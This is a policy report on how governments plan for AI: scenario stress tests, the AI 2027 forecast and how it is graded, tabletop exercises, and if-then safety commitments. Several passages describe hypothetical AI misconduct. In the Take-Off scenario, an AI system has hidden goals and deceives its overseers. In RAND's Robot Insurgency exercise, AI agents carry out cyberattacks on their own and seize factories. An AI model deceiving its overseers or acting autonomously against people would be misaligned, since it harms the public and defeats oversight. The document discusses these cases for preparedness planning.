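Suppose a British government plans a retraining guarantee. Anyone who loses a job to automation will receive £20,000 and a place on a one-year course. The Treasury expects 100,000 claimants a year, which would cost £2 billion in payments, and will fund these from income tax. An AI system from a leading American company will assess the claims and teach most of the courses. In a stress test, officials ask whether this plan would still work in each scenario and where it would fail.

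In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 and AI replaces few people outside the most junior roles, mainly in software, customer service and accountancy. The budget is large enough, but some employers save money by hiring fewer junior staff. A graduate who never found a first job can't claim anything because she hasn't lost a job, even though AI has harmed her prospects as much as those of someone who was laid off.

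Transformation Economy puts more strain on the plan. From 2029, AI can do most of a remote worker's tasks, many companies automate suddenly, and only half the people they replace find new jobs. If a million people claimed, the payments would cost £20 billion a year, just as income tax revenue was falling and profits were going overseas. Courses in office skills would be little help, because the new jobs require manual dexterity, physical presence or human contact. A diplomatic dispute might also interrupt the payments, because two American companies supply the leading systems and access can depend on political alignment.

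In Take-Off, job losses are even greater but the economy grows rapidly. The country could afford the guarantee, but a rising share of national income goes to the owners of capital, so a scheme funded from wages would draw on a shrinking share. The AI assessor is a more serious problem, because the leading system in this scenario acquired hidden goals during training and deceives its human overseers. If the government bought that system, it would give the system control over the incomes of millions of people.

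Officials could now revise the plan to let first-time jobseekers in affected occupations claim as well. This would help in all three futures, because entry-level hiring also collapses in Transformation Economy and Take-Off. That makes it a robust option, meaning an action that does acceptably well across many different futures. Funding the scheme partly from taxes on capital would matter in two of the three. Keeping enough staff to assess claims without AI would also matter in two, because it would protect claimants from a hostile system in Take-Off and from a loss of access in Transformation Economy.

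The result still depends on the judgement of the people running the test. Another team might think a million claimants is far too many, or notice a problem with fraud that this one missed. The policy-off rule also makes the later scenarios somewhat artificial. A government facing mass unemployment would surely change its taxes, and the Government Office for Science itself called it implausible that ministers would do nothing before 2030.

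Besides stress testing, the Government Office for Science recommends backcasting, in which officials describe the future they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead to it. It also suggests adding a sudden shock to a scenario. For example, officials might ask what would happen if government safety checks failed because nobody could test a general-purpose system for every use.

### "AI 2027", a forecast told as a story

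Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) instead published a single detailed story, *AI 2027*, with dates and numbers, and said their goal was to predict accurately. The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that focuses on AI that can speed up AI research. By March 2027 OpenBrain has AI programmers better than its best human ones. Its AI keeps improving, and in October 2027, before it reaches superintelligence, the story splits into a "race" ending and a more hopeful "slowdown" ending.

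The team wrote the story one period at a time to the end, then threw the draft away and started over. They drew on comments from over 100 people and on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play decision-makers facing an invented crisis. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had written a rougher scenario in 2021, in which he correctly anticipated US chip export controls and $100 million training runs.

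A detailed story is easier to check than a vague one but less likely to come true in full. If a story has ten steps and each is 80% likely once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all ten is about 11%. Eli Lifland, another of the writers, accepted this trade-off in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). The writers had wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail, and he thought specific hypotheses were worth working through, even unlikely ones.

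The AI Futures Project first graded its own predictions in February 2026, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). It estimated how fast each measured quantity had moved compared with the scenario, and found that overall progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, something that takes ten months in the scenario takes about 15 in reality.

The individual predictions varied widely in accuracy. The story had AI reaching 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, by the middle of 2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, barely above the starting point of 72%. OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, ahead of the predicted $18 billion. The leading American company was at most two months ahead of its rivals, while OpenBrain, its counterpart in the story, was three to nine months ahead. Most of the predictions without numbers, such as the arrival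 of useful but unreliable AI agents, were on schedule.

The 65% figure also depended on how the graders combined their results. They averaged across categories because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power and would otherwise have dominated. A plain average of the predictions gave 75%, and their median was 84%. Growth in the length of coding tasks AI could complete was at 66% of the pace predicted in a graph the team had shared in 2025, which contained an error, but at 104% of the pace in a central path from the team's model.

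Outsiders have found it harder to score the story as a whole. *AI 2027 Update* (April 2026), a review by FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had worked on the original date estimates and expected slower progress, describes many close parallels. In the story, AI becomes good at hacking as a side effect of learning to program. Anthropic gave almost the same explanation for the hacking abilities of its Claude Mythos Preview, which it released to only about 40 organisations. FutureSearch moved its median date for superhuman programmers from 2032 to 2031, but still thought March 2027 unlikely.

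Some of the parallels are loose. In the story, officials remove individual "AI safety sympathizers" from sensitive work. FutureSearch compared this with the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic, an entire company, a supply chain risk after it refused certain military terms. Whether that counts as a successful prediction depends on how strict the reader is, and a story with hundreds of details offers many chances for such matches. Grading would be fairer if graders wrote down what counts as success for each prediction before looking at the outcome.

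*ai 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality*, posted in April 2026, tracked 53 of the story's predictions for about a year. Most predictions about AI abilities were behind schedule, while those on safety, security and governance had done better. Planners who wait for a general measure of ability to reach some level may therefore face a particular danger before they act.

By the summer, events matched the story more closely. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimated that real progress was running at 70–90% of the story's pace. In October, Todd (2026) compared a range of forecasts with 18 months of progress in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, and ranked *AI 2027* among the most accurate. His ranking is only partly independent because he took the 70–90% figure from the story's writers, but he also compared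 revenues himself. The story had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

Then, in November, METR, a group that measures what AI systems can do unaided, estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically. The estimate was rough, and METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. It thought AI might be responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold, five months ahead of the story. They now expect that, without a deliberate slowdown, there will be an AI researcher in 2027 so good that a company would rather dismiss its human researchers than do without it.

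The team's forecasting model did poorly on the same result. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive version had given under a 4% chance of such an acceleration by November. The story was more accurate than the mathematical model its writers built later, but with only one story and one technology to judge by, luck could explain much of that.

### What a dated story is good for

*AI 2027* is useful for checking deadlines because officials can compare its timeline with their own. In the story, the leading company has superhuman AI programmers at work 23 months after the scenario's publication. If the retraining guarantee needed three years of legislation and recruitment, it would not be ready in time, however its benefits were redesigned. The British scenarios are less suited to this check because they mostly describe how things stand in 2030.

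The story also has the advantage that events can prove it wrong. The Government Office for Science attaches no probabilities to its five scenarios and expects the real future to combine elements of all of them, so almost no outcome could show the set to be mistaken. That is acceptable in a tool for testing policies, but predictions with dates are more useful for deciding whose picture of AI to trust.

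Those dates can mislead readers, however. When *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later. So many people misread this that the team added a correction to the page in November 2025.

The writers' own dates have also changed a lot. At the beginning of 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimate was late 2029 for the arrival of an AI programmer so useful that a company would sooner lay off its human software engineers than stop using it. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median to the middle of 2028, and by August it was November 2027. A ministry that had tied its plans to his latest estimate would have rewritten them twice in eight months. In August, Lifland's median for the same event was January 2030, and he gave a 10% chance of it coming after October 2070.

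A government that tested its policies only against *AI 2027* would prepare for just one sequence of events. In the story, China is a major rival, but FutureSearch noticed little sign of that rivalry in the first year. A policy designed around it might do nothing about a danger from an American company or a criminal group. It makes more sense to use a story with specific dates as one test among several, mainly for questions about timing.

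### How far to trust AI forecasts

Most scenarios contain forecasts, even when their writers say they aren't predicting anything, because someone has to decide which futures are plausible. In a RAND report, Sarma and colleagues advise officials not to rely on any particular year. They cite a study of 95 past predictions about AI in which experts did no better than laypeople. A forecaster with an excellent record on questions about the next year may still be poor at distant, vaguely worded ones, and rewording the same survey question can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years.

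The tools behind the forecasts are also immature. Most of the influential forecasting models were each built by a single team or person, and other researchers have rarely tried to reproduce them. Tests of AI ability quickly become less useful. In 2020, GPT-3 scored about 43% on MMLU, a test covering 57 academic subjects. By 2023, GPT-4 scored 86.4%, close to human experts, and the test could no longer separate the best AI models.

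Sarma and colleagues have the most confidence in the growth of computing power, the sums that companies invest and the general movement of forecasts towards earlier dates. They have moderate confidence that the statistical relationship between computing power, data and performance will continue to hold, and little confidence in particular dates or predictions of economic effects. A scenario writer can therefore treat growth in computing power as a fairly firm assumption, but should vary the date of transformative AI and its effect on jobs across scenarios.

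Forecasters can also all make the same mistake. In Todd's comparison, AI advanced much faster than expected by both the general public and superforecasters, who are people with outstanding records on geopolitical questions. AI experts came closer but also expected slower progress than occurred. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would take until about 2054 to solve an unsolved mathematical problem as hard as a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven with a million-dollar reward. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Averaging many opinions does not correct an error that nearly everyone makes, so a set of scenarios should include at least one in which AI advances much faster than the consensus forecast and at least one in which it advances much more slowly.

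Forecasts also affect the events they describe. Gordon Moore's observation that the number of components on a chip doubled at a regular rate became a target for the semiconductor industry. Moore said that companies kept to that rate because they knew they would otherwise fall behind. Sarma and colleagues think AI forecasts can work the same way. A forecast of rapid progress attracts money and talent, which may bring the predicted date closer, while a forecast of slow progress may encourage complacency.

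A warning can have the opposite effect and prevent what it predicts. Lifland and colleagues published their November forecast with a call to pause or slow the development of the most advanced AI. If governments followed that advice, the predicted systems would arrive late or not at all, and a careless grader would mark the forecast wrong. The team's forecasts therefore assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Sarma and colleagues recommend more conditional forecasts, which estimate what would happen under each of several policies. These would also be more useful to officials, who learn little about which policy to choose from hearing that an event has a 20% chance.

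### Whether scenarios improve decisions

Scenario planning is popular, but there is little evidence that it improves decisions. The Government Office for Science reports that departments across government have used its scenarios and regularly ask for them, which shows that the scenarios are in demand. To show that they improve decisions, someone would have to compare officials who used them with similar officials who did not.

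Scenario workshops are hard to study because each is different and participants rarely record how they reached their conclusions. Poudyal (2026) designed a more repeatable version in *Stress-testing university AI governance*. He collected 133 public documents from five universities in Western Australia and wrote 15 scenarios covering five kinds of activity at three levels of AI independence. For example, a student might use AI to help with a draft at the lowest level, to produce an assignment at the middle level, and to complete a whole semester's work at the highest.

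For each of the 75 combinations of university and scenario, Poudyal checked whether the documents led to an accountable decision. This required someone with authority to decide, stated criteria, a procedure that an affected person could follow, and protection for the rights at stake. He fixed the documents, scenarios, and scoring rules before he began, so that he could not adjust them to suit the results.

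The documents gave a clear answer in six cases and left the decision to someone with the proper authority to make it in 14 more. The other 55 had no adequate route to a decision. An adequate route existed in 16 of the 25 cases where AI assisted a person, four of the 25 where a person delegated a task to AI, and none of those where AI acted largely by itself. The usual fault was that a document named a responsible person or office but did not explain how they should decide.

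This is good evidence that a stress test can find gaps that a count of policies would miss. The universities might still make good decisions, because sensible staff may handle a new problem well without written rules. Poudyal scored every case himself, with no second coder, and his rules were strict. Vague authority alone was enough to fail a case, and it was present in 50 of the 55 failures, so a more lenient standard on that point could have changed the result considerably. The study had no comparison group and did not follow the universities afterwards, so it provides no effect size for the quality of decisions.

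A proper trial would give many teams the same policy problem, randomly assign half to work with scenarios and half with ordinary briefings, and have judges rate the resulting plans without knowing which teams had used scenarios. If 50% of teams produced a sound plan without scenarios and 65% did so with scenarios, researchers would need about 170 teams in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. No government has 340 teams of officials to spare. Researchers could recruit students more easily, but students do not face the budgets, rivalries and ministers that shape a real decision.

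The best argument for scenarios is therefore practical. A small team can test a draft policy against several possible futures in a few days, and finding even one serious flaw before the policy becomes law would easily justify the effort. This supports modest use of scenarios, but it would not justify a large permanent scenario unit without some sign that officials change their plans as a result.

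### Signs of a weak set

With too few scenarios, it can be hard to see why a policy fails. The clearest sign of this problem is that two factors always change together. In the 2026 British set, Take-Off is the only scenario with the most capable AI, and it also has the worst security and the worst international cooperation. If a policy fails in Take-Off, officials can't easily tell whether very capable AI was enough to make it fail or whether it would have worked with AI that people could trust. They can find out by changing one score at a time, for instance by running Take-Off again with trustworthy AI.

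The set also has no future in which AI becomes extremely capable but organisations are slow to use it, which is close to what Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect. The Government Office for Science acknowledges that it generally assumed better AI would lead to more adoption, and that law, culture or limited access might prevent this. Six factors with five possible scores each allow 15,625 combinations, so any set of five scenarios will leave out a great deal. Exercises that let players steer a scenario somewhere new, and emergency plans that sample many scenarios at once, can cover some of what a short list omits.

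Users can narrow a set of scenarios further. When Britain's Department of Health and Social Care adapted the scenarios, it took high AI capability as given and kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. It reasoned that the important question for the health service was how to use and govern advanced AI, rather than whether such AI would exist. That seems reasonable for testing how hospitals would cope with rapid change. But with only those three scenarios, the department could not learn whether it would waste money on infrastructure if progress slowed.

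Overly comfortable scenarios are a harder problem to notice, because everyone involved may be happy with them. Officials should be suspicious if their existing plan works in every scenario, or if the worst one requires only a larger budget. Sarma and colleagues warn planners against settling on futures that seem pleasant and probable, and argue that preparations for harder futures often work well in easier ones too. Augmented Growth could become such a default, because it has secure AI, stable unemployment and an economic boom. A busy department could easily treat it as the expected future and the other four as remote possibilities.

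If a set of scenarios contains only bad futures, officials may restrict useful technology and neglect to plan for its benefits. The 2023 set had this weakness, so adding Augmented Growth improved it, provided that departments also test their plans against the harsher scenarios.

Slow publication can make a good set of scenarios obsolete. The Government Office for Science hurried to develop the first scenarios in time for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, and warned that parts might soon be out of date. The finished document is dated January 2024 but was not published until April 2025. According to METR's figures, the length of software task that the best models could complete with a 50% success rate rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. At that average rate, it would grow about 30-fold during a 15-month delay.

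A set of scenarios is out of date when events it places in the future have already happened. The second edition showed signs of this within months. In both of its slow scenarios, AI in 2030 still has limited ability to produce new insights, and only the faster scenarios list mathematics among the fields in which AI far outperforms experts. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of open mathematical problems. The slow scenarios can still be useful for thinking about hospitals or schools, where progress may stall for other reasons, but their account of what AI can do needs correcting. Publishing a short correction every few months, as the *AI 2027* team does with its forecasts, would fix such errors sooner than waiting three years for another full edition.

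## Rehearsing decisions in exercises and games

Officials in a tabletop exercise have to choose within the hour, with incomplete information and colleagues who want something different. This gives them much less time to think than testing a policy against a written scenario, which can take days.

Such exercises on AI are becoming common. In July 2026 American lawmakers practised responding to AI-enabled Chinese cyberattacks in a simulated crisis over Taiwan (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*). AI companies also run them, according to *OpenAI Wargaming Response in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster* (Wilkins, 2026). In October Japan's finance minister said that the G7 countries would run exercises on AI risks too, though officials had not announced a date (EconoTimes, 2026, *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial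 Intelligence Risks*).

### How an exercise is built

Organisers start with the purpose because it determines who should play and for how long. RAND wants its "Day After" exercises to show which questions officials would need answered in an AI crisis, and which capabilities and ready-made plans they would wish they had. Since nobody knows which expertise will matter, RAND wants many different groups to play, so each exercise lasts two hours and requires no preparation. According to RAND's Rich Girven, his team had run nine scenarios a total of 52 times by October 2025. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the centre's total in the hundreds.

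*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes one of these exercises in full. Ten to 16 people play the cabinet-level committee that advises the American president on national security, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. Each player defends the interests of a department but does not have to imitate anyone who has run it.

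The story begins 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world much like the present. A cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and power and water systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. An expert briefs the players, who ask questions and discuss what to recommend. The organisers then introduce new information, which exercise designers call an inject. A week later in the story, investigators have discovered that AI agents carried out the attack on their own. The agents are spreading worldwide and taking control of factories.

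Someone also has to decide what happens as a result of the players' choices, which is called adjudication. In larger games a separate team of referees does this, sometimes with dice. RAND's exercise hardly needs adjudication because its designers wrote the second turn in advance, so players get the same news whatever they ordered in the first. This makes groups easier to compare, but the players never find out whether their orders would have worked.

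In the debrief, the facilitator asks players what they now think of their earlier choices. Some groups also work backwards to identify what the government could have done beforehand. Notetakers record the discussion. Analysts then compare notes from several runs and publish an after-action report.

### What players wanted in RAND's crises

RAND ran Robot Insurgency four times in two months, beginning in spring 2025. The players' advice depended on whom they blamed for the attack. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prepare for a Chinese move against Taiwan, but if it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's immediate help in locking down networks. The United States could hardly do both, so players asked for a way to trace AI-enabled attacks quickly. They also identified some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that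 might be infected.

All four groups wanted to shut down the infected machines but doubted the government could. Their ideas for attacking the AI ranged from cutting off a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Two groups discussed the public's role and could not agree whether civilians should destroy dangerous machines themselves.

In another RAND exercise, China starts a $200 billion programme to build artificial general intelligence within a year, and an American company then announces that it has already succeeded and asks for government support. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of the exercise. Players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American development or hinder China's, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's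 lead in exchange for an understanding with China. Inviting different players could therefore have produced different advice.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises held by RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila, one each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 serving senior officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model built with government backing, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model that anyone could download, so pressuring FlowGPT's developer would no longer solve the problem.

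The officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis, because their governments had no agreed threshold for declaring one. They also had to rely on the developer's own account of how dangerous its model was. Acting against the company would have meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong project.

### Forty-three games of Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is a longer and more competitive game in which every team tries to develop transformative AI. Two teams play the American and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games that three facilitators ran between September 2020 and July 2024.

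A turn covers two years. Each team chooses up to two policy actions, of any kind they can think of, and divides its research effort among possible technologies. The teams commit to their choices without seeing one another's, and can keep some of them secret afterwards. The facilitator then resolves all the choices at once, using dice and each team's scores for soft, hard and cyber power. When a team deploys the most advanced AI, a dice roll determines whether it is safe.

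Players stole AI models or research secrets in every game. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from deploying its system. In about a third of the most recent games, China invaded Taiwan to take its chip factories. Players rarely agreed to slow down or develop AI jointly, and when they did, at least one party usually broke the agreement in secret. No team delayed deployment because of an imminent safety concern, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. The games that ended well often included a pause before anyone had built the most advanced systems.

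The rules produced some of these patterns. The designers deliberately had companies race ahead and cause problems unless governments acted early, so it is no surprise that governments usually seemed slow and reactive. The refusal to delay is more interesting, because players had a real choice and many of them knew a lot about AI safety. But they made that choice at the end of a game, when they had little left to do except deploy and would not have to live with the result.

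The players also differed from the people they represented. Groups from AI companies, universities, think tanks and insurers took part, but the paper's breakdown has no category for government bodies. Most games took place in Britain or online, and none in China. The players were mainly Western and were much less comfortable in Chinese roles. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that "China" took safety at least as seriously as the United States, but this result reflects how Westerners imagine China.

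RAND had a similar difficulty. Of the 50 players in Robot Insurgency, 33 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere, and the fourth run was the only one in which every player was a current or former official.

Organisers claim that exercises like these can predict how people will behave, reveal gaps in plans and teach the players. The evidence is much stronger for some of these benefits than for others.

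### Can role-play predict what people will do?

The best evidence on prediction comes from experiments on ordinary disputes. *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) used six real conflicts whose outcomes participants were unlikely to know. Some people read a description and picked the most likely decision from a list, and 21 game theorists did the same using their expertise. Others, mostly university students, took roles in the conflict and negotiated with the other parties, typically for up to an hour. Each group's decision counted as its forecast.

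| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists' protest over government support | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| Proposed deal between a manufacturer and a retailer | 33% | 5% | 31% | 75% |
| American football pay dispute | 25% | 27% | 29% | 60% |
| Steel company's investment | 33% | 29% | 22% | 59% |
| Drug company with an unsafe product | 20% | 34% | 84% | 76% |
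| Nurses' pay dispute | 33% | 68% | 50% | 82% |
| Average | 27% | 28% | 37% | 64% |

Game theorists might have done badly because the conflicts did not suit their methods, so *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (Green, 2004) added three conflicts of the kinds game theorists preferred. Across eight conflicts, role-play forecasts were right 62% of the time, game theorists' 31% and those of students using unaided judgement 32%. *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts* found that conflict experts did no better than the students when they used no formal method, but were right 45% of the time when they systematically compared the dispute with earlier ones. *Role Thinking* (Green and Armstrong, 2011) examined the common advice to imagine oneself in the other side's position. It recommended having groups act out the conflict instead, which gave the right answer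 60% of the time across nine conflicts.

In the drug company case, role-players only had to agree among themselves, because nobody played the patients. In *Assessing Game Theory*, Armstrong (2002) looked at the cases where people with opposing roles met, and found that role-play led game theory by 61% to 28%. He also thought the study's design had favoured the game theorists. But Armstrong was not neutral, since he had written four of the six case descriptions and gathered much of the data.

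Other criticisms are harder to answer. Only 21 of the 558 game theorists Green first contacted sent usable replies. The people who wrote the descriptions generally knew how each dispute had ended and may have emphasised the facts that turned out to matter. Green's significance tests treated every forecast as independent, although dozens concerned the same dispute. Even so, role-play beat unaided judgement in all six conflicts, which would happen one time in 64 if the two methods were equally good.

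A single role-play still predicts the wrong decision more than a third of the time. In five of the six conflicts in Green's study, most groups reached the actual decision, so an organiser who wants a forecast should run the same situation with several groups and use the most common result.

It is unclear how far these results apply to AI exercises. Green's players received an accurate description of a real dispute between a few people, so their forecasts could be checked against the outcome. AI exercises start from an invented situation and have no real outcome to check against. Role-play might help to forecast how two governments would bargain in a given crisis, but not whether that crisis will happen or how a rogue AI would behave. In Robot Insurgency, the AI does only what RAND's designers wrote for it. Girven describes the goal of the series as preparedness, not prediction.

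### Finding gaps and teaching players

There is better reason to believe that exercises find gaps. If 15 senior officials cannot say what would make an AI incident a national crisis, their government probably either has no clear rule or has not made it known to them. A single exercise can reveal such a problem, even if its scenario is unlikely.

However, players sometimes report a gap in their own knowledge as a gap in the government's plans. When RAND's players asked for a list of vulnerable infrastructure, a real cabinet secretary might have been able to get one by calling an agency. Organisers should check each reported gap with the responsible office before publishing it. They should also be wary of gaps that the scenario was bound to produce. For example, RAND's players asked for better ways to identify an attacker after being given a scenario in which the attacker was unknown. Smith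 and colleagues plan to give future players some of the missing capabilities and see whether these help, which would be a much better test than asking players what they want.

The evidence that these games teach players is weak. Gruetzemacher and colleagues reported that players became more willing to take transformative AI seriously and more humble about planning, but they based this on their own impressions during and just after the games. They had a separate study with surveys and interviews under way. Three people helped to design the game, run it and write about it, and only 17 of the 43 games had a completed record form. Many players also had little basic material left to learn, since in at least 25 games more than half of them worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

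A game can also teach something false. The designers of Intelligence Rising made AI advance faster than they expected it to in reality, so that players would conclude that progress might surprise them. Real progress was closer to the game than to the designers' estimates. If it had been slower, the same game would have misled players, and a survey would still have recorded a large change in their beliefs.

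### Lessons without an owner

An exercise can produce a correct lesson that nobody uses. Before the New Zealand government split its remaining electricity generator into three in 1999, the electricity company Contact Energy had its executives play the managers of the generating companies to learn how companies in the wholesale market would behave after the split. The players behaved so differently from what the executives expected of real competitors that the company ignored the result. A manager later told Green that the role-play had foretold the future, "as we were to find out to our cost". During the Vietnam War, senior American officers role-played the bombing of North Vietnam and found that not bombing would work better than either limited or full-scale bombing. The administration ignored this finding too, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *role playing as a forecasting tool*. People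 tend to retell such stories because the ignored warning proved right, so these stories are poor evidence of how often exercises are right, but they do show that leaders can order an exercise, or take part in one, and still reject its result.

More often, nobody is responsible for acting on a lesson, which was also a problem after Exercise Cygnus, Britain's 2016 pandemic rehearsal. The Robot Insurgency report proposes seven capabilities and five sets of plans for "the U.S. government or other actors" to consider, but it does not assign them to particular offices or set deadlines, which RAND has no authority to do. A government running its own exercise has that authority, and should end the debrief by giving each accepted lesson to a named official with a date for reporting back. Someone who can give those officials orders therefore needs to be at the debrief.

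### Testing whether an exercise changed plans

An organiser can test whether an exercise changed a department's plans without recruiting a second department for comparison. Before the exercise, the organiser and the department list 20 weaknesses in the emergency plan, such as no out-of-hours contact at an AI company or no rule for who may disconnect a government system. The organiser saves a copy of the plan, draws ten weaknesses at random and writes a scenario that forces players to deal with them. The department keeps the full list and can work on any of the 20.

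Six months later, a reviewer who does not know which ten weaknesses the exercise covered compares the old plan with the new one and counts how many the department has fixed. Suppose it has fixed six of the ten that players rehearsed and two of the others. The two fixes to unrehearsed weaknesses suggest that the department would have fixed about two of the rehearsed ones anyway. The exercise therefore probably accounts for about four fixes, rather than the eight that a simple before-and-after comparison would attribute to it.

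The rehearsed weaknesses would come out ahead by at least that much about one time in 12 by luck alone, so the organiser should repeat the test in several departments. Staff might also have fixed the rehearsed problems by neglecting the others, which would exaggerate the benefit. To check, the organiser can count how many weaknesses the department fixed in the six months before the exercise. If it was already fixing eight every half-year, the exercise changed which problems staff worked on but not how many they solved.

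## Turning analysis into rules and institutions

After an exercise or a scenario test, officials usually have a list of problems to fix. Turning one of these into a working rule takes several decisions, and it helps to make them in order. Policy designers name the harm, find out who can prevent it, choose an instrument such as a voluntary standard or a law, and check that someone has the legal authority to use it. They then decide what will trigger action, who will check compliance and when to review the rule.

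If-then commitments illustrate these steps well because companies and legislatures have tried several versions. Policy researchers developed the idea in 2023, leading AI companies wrote it into their safety policies, and lawmakers in Europe and the United States then drew on those policies. In February 2026 Anthropic, one of the first companies to adopt the idea, withdrew its central promise.

### A harm narrow enough to test for

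Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop if-then commitments, explained them in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A developer promises to put safeguards in place if a model has a certain capability, and to delay releasing the model, or even stop developing it, until the safeguards are ready.

In his main example, a model might act as an expert adviser and guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon, so that far more people could make one. This harm is narrow enough to test, unlike "misuse" in general, because an evaluator can check whether novices get further with the model than without it.

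It is also easier to see who can prevent a narrow harm. In this case it is mainly the developer, who trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and guards its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). If the weights are stolen or released publicly, users can undo that training and the developer can do little, so prevention depends on others, such as the companies that sell laboratory supplies.

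Karnofsky's example commitment therefore allows a developer to release the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined person from getting such advice, and to store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal the weights. A developer who cannot meet these conditions should not release the model or even keep it.

People who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can still accept this bargain. Those who expect a dangerous capability to arrive soon get important safeguards, while those who think it is far away expect to pay for little more than testing. But when a model comes close to having the capability, keeping the promise starts to cost the company money, which gives it a reason to reconsider.

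### Promises first, laws later

If-then commitments began as voluntary company policies, which companies can write in months without legal authority. Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023. A year later, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had similar policies, and 16 companies had said they would produce one. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), 12 companies published or updated such policies in 2025.

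Karnofsky hoped that companies would find out which tests and security measures were practical before governments made any of them compulsory. Something like this happened. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the companies' frameworks as a foundation for the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

These laws require companies to have a framework but leave much of its content to them. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, though companies can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the code, developers of the most capable models define risk tiers by measurable capabilities and go ahead with a model only if they judge the risk acceptable. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, including the thresholds they use to recognise dangerous capabilities. They must also report critical safety incidents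 within 15 days. The RAISE Act has similar aims but allows only 72 hours to report an incident.

Under SB 53, California can fine a company that breaks its own framework. But the company may rewrite the framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore holds a company to its current framework but does not stop it from adopting a weaker one later. A legislature that wants a firm minimum has to write it into law and keep it up to date.

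Definitions are another difficulty. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state, international and company rules up to June 2026, warns that disagreements over definitions and scope seem small but have often held up legislation. For example, two people who agree that the law should prevent AI catastrophes could have very different laws in mind. California's SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" for existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and deals with California's definition in a separate document.

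### Choosing a trigger

Karnofsky calls the capability that sets off the safeguards a tripwire. The ideal test for his example would give novices a model and basic equipment, ask them to make and release a weapon, and compare their success with that of novices without the model. Nobody can run that experiment, so evaluators use substitutes. They can give novices laboratory tasks of similar difficulty that involve a harmless pathogen. They can also have a human expert play a future model over a chat service, which shows where novices get stuck and what advice helps them most.

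The most common tests are much cheaper and consist of questions about chemistry and biology. A model that fails them is unlikely to replace an expert adviser. A model that passes might still be unable to help anyone build a weapon, because answering questions is easier than guiding practical work. As models improve, the cheap tests stop being reassuring, and developers have to run expensive ones or add safeguards without knowing whether they need them. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons.

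Companies also defined their triggers differently. In September 2024, according to the Carnegie Endowment paper, the policies of the three leading companies treated weapons advice as follows:

| Company | Trigger | Required safeguards | If they are not ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A "high" or "critical" risk score for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Measures that bring the score down, and protection of the weights | No release above "medium" and no further development above "high" |
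| Anthropic | A substantial increase in the risk of deliberate catastrophe | Strong measures against misuse, and security that non-state attackers are unlikely to defeat | A pause in release and development as needed |
| Google DeepMind | A "critical capability level" similar to Karnofsky's tripwire | Measures that the company chooses case by case | A pause, or additional protocols |

OpenAI scored a model after applying safeguards, so it could release a very capable model if it believed the safeguards worked. Anthropic's trigger was broader than Karnofsky's but less specific. Google DeepMind left itself the most discretion, although it intended to match particular safeguards to particular capabilities later. A regulator would have needed to see how each company applied its policy to tell which was strictest in practice.

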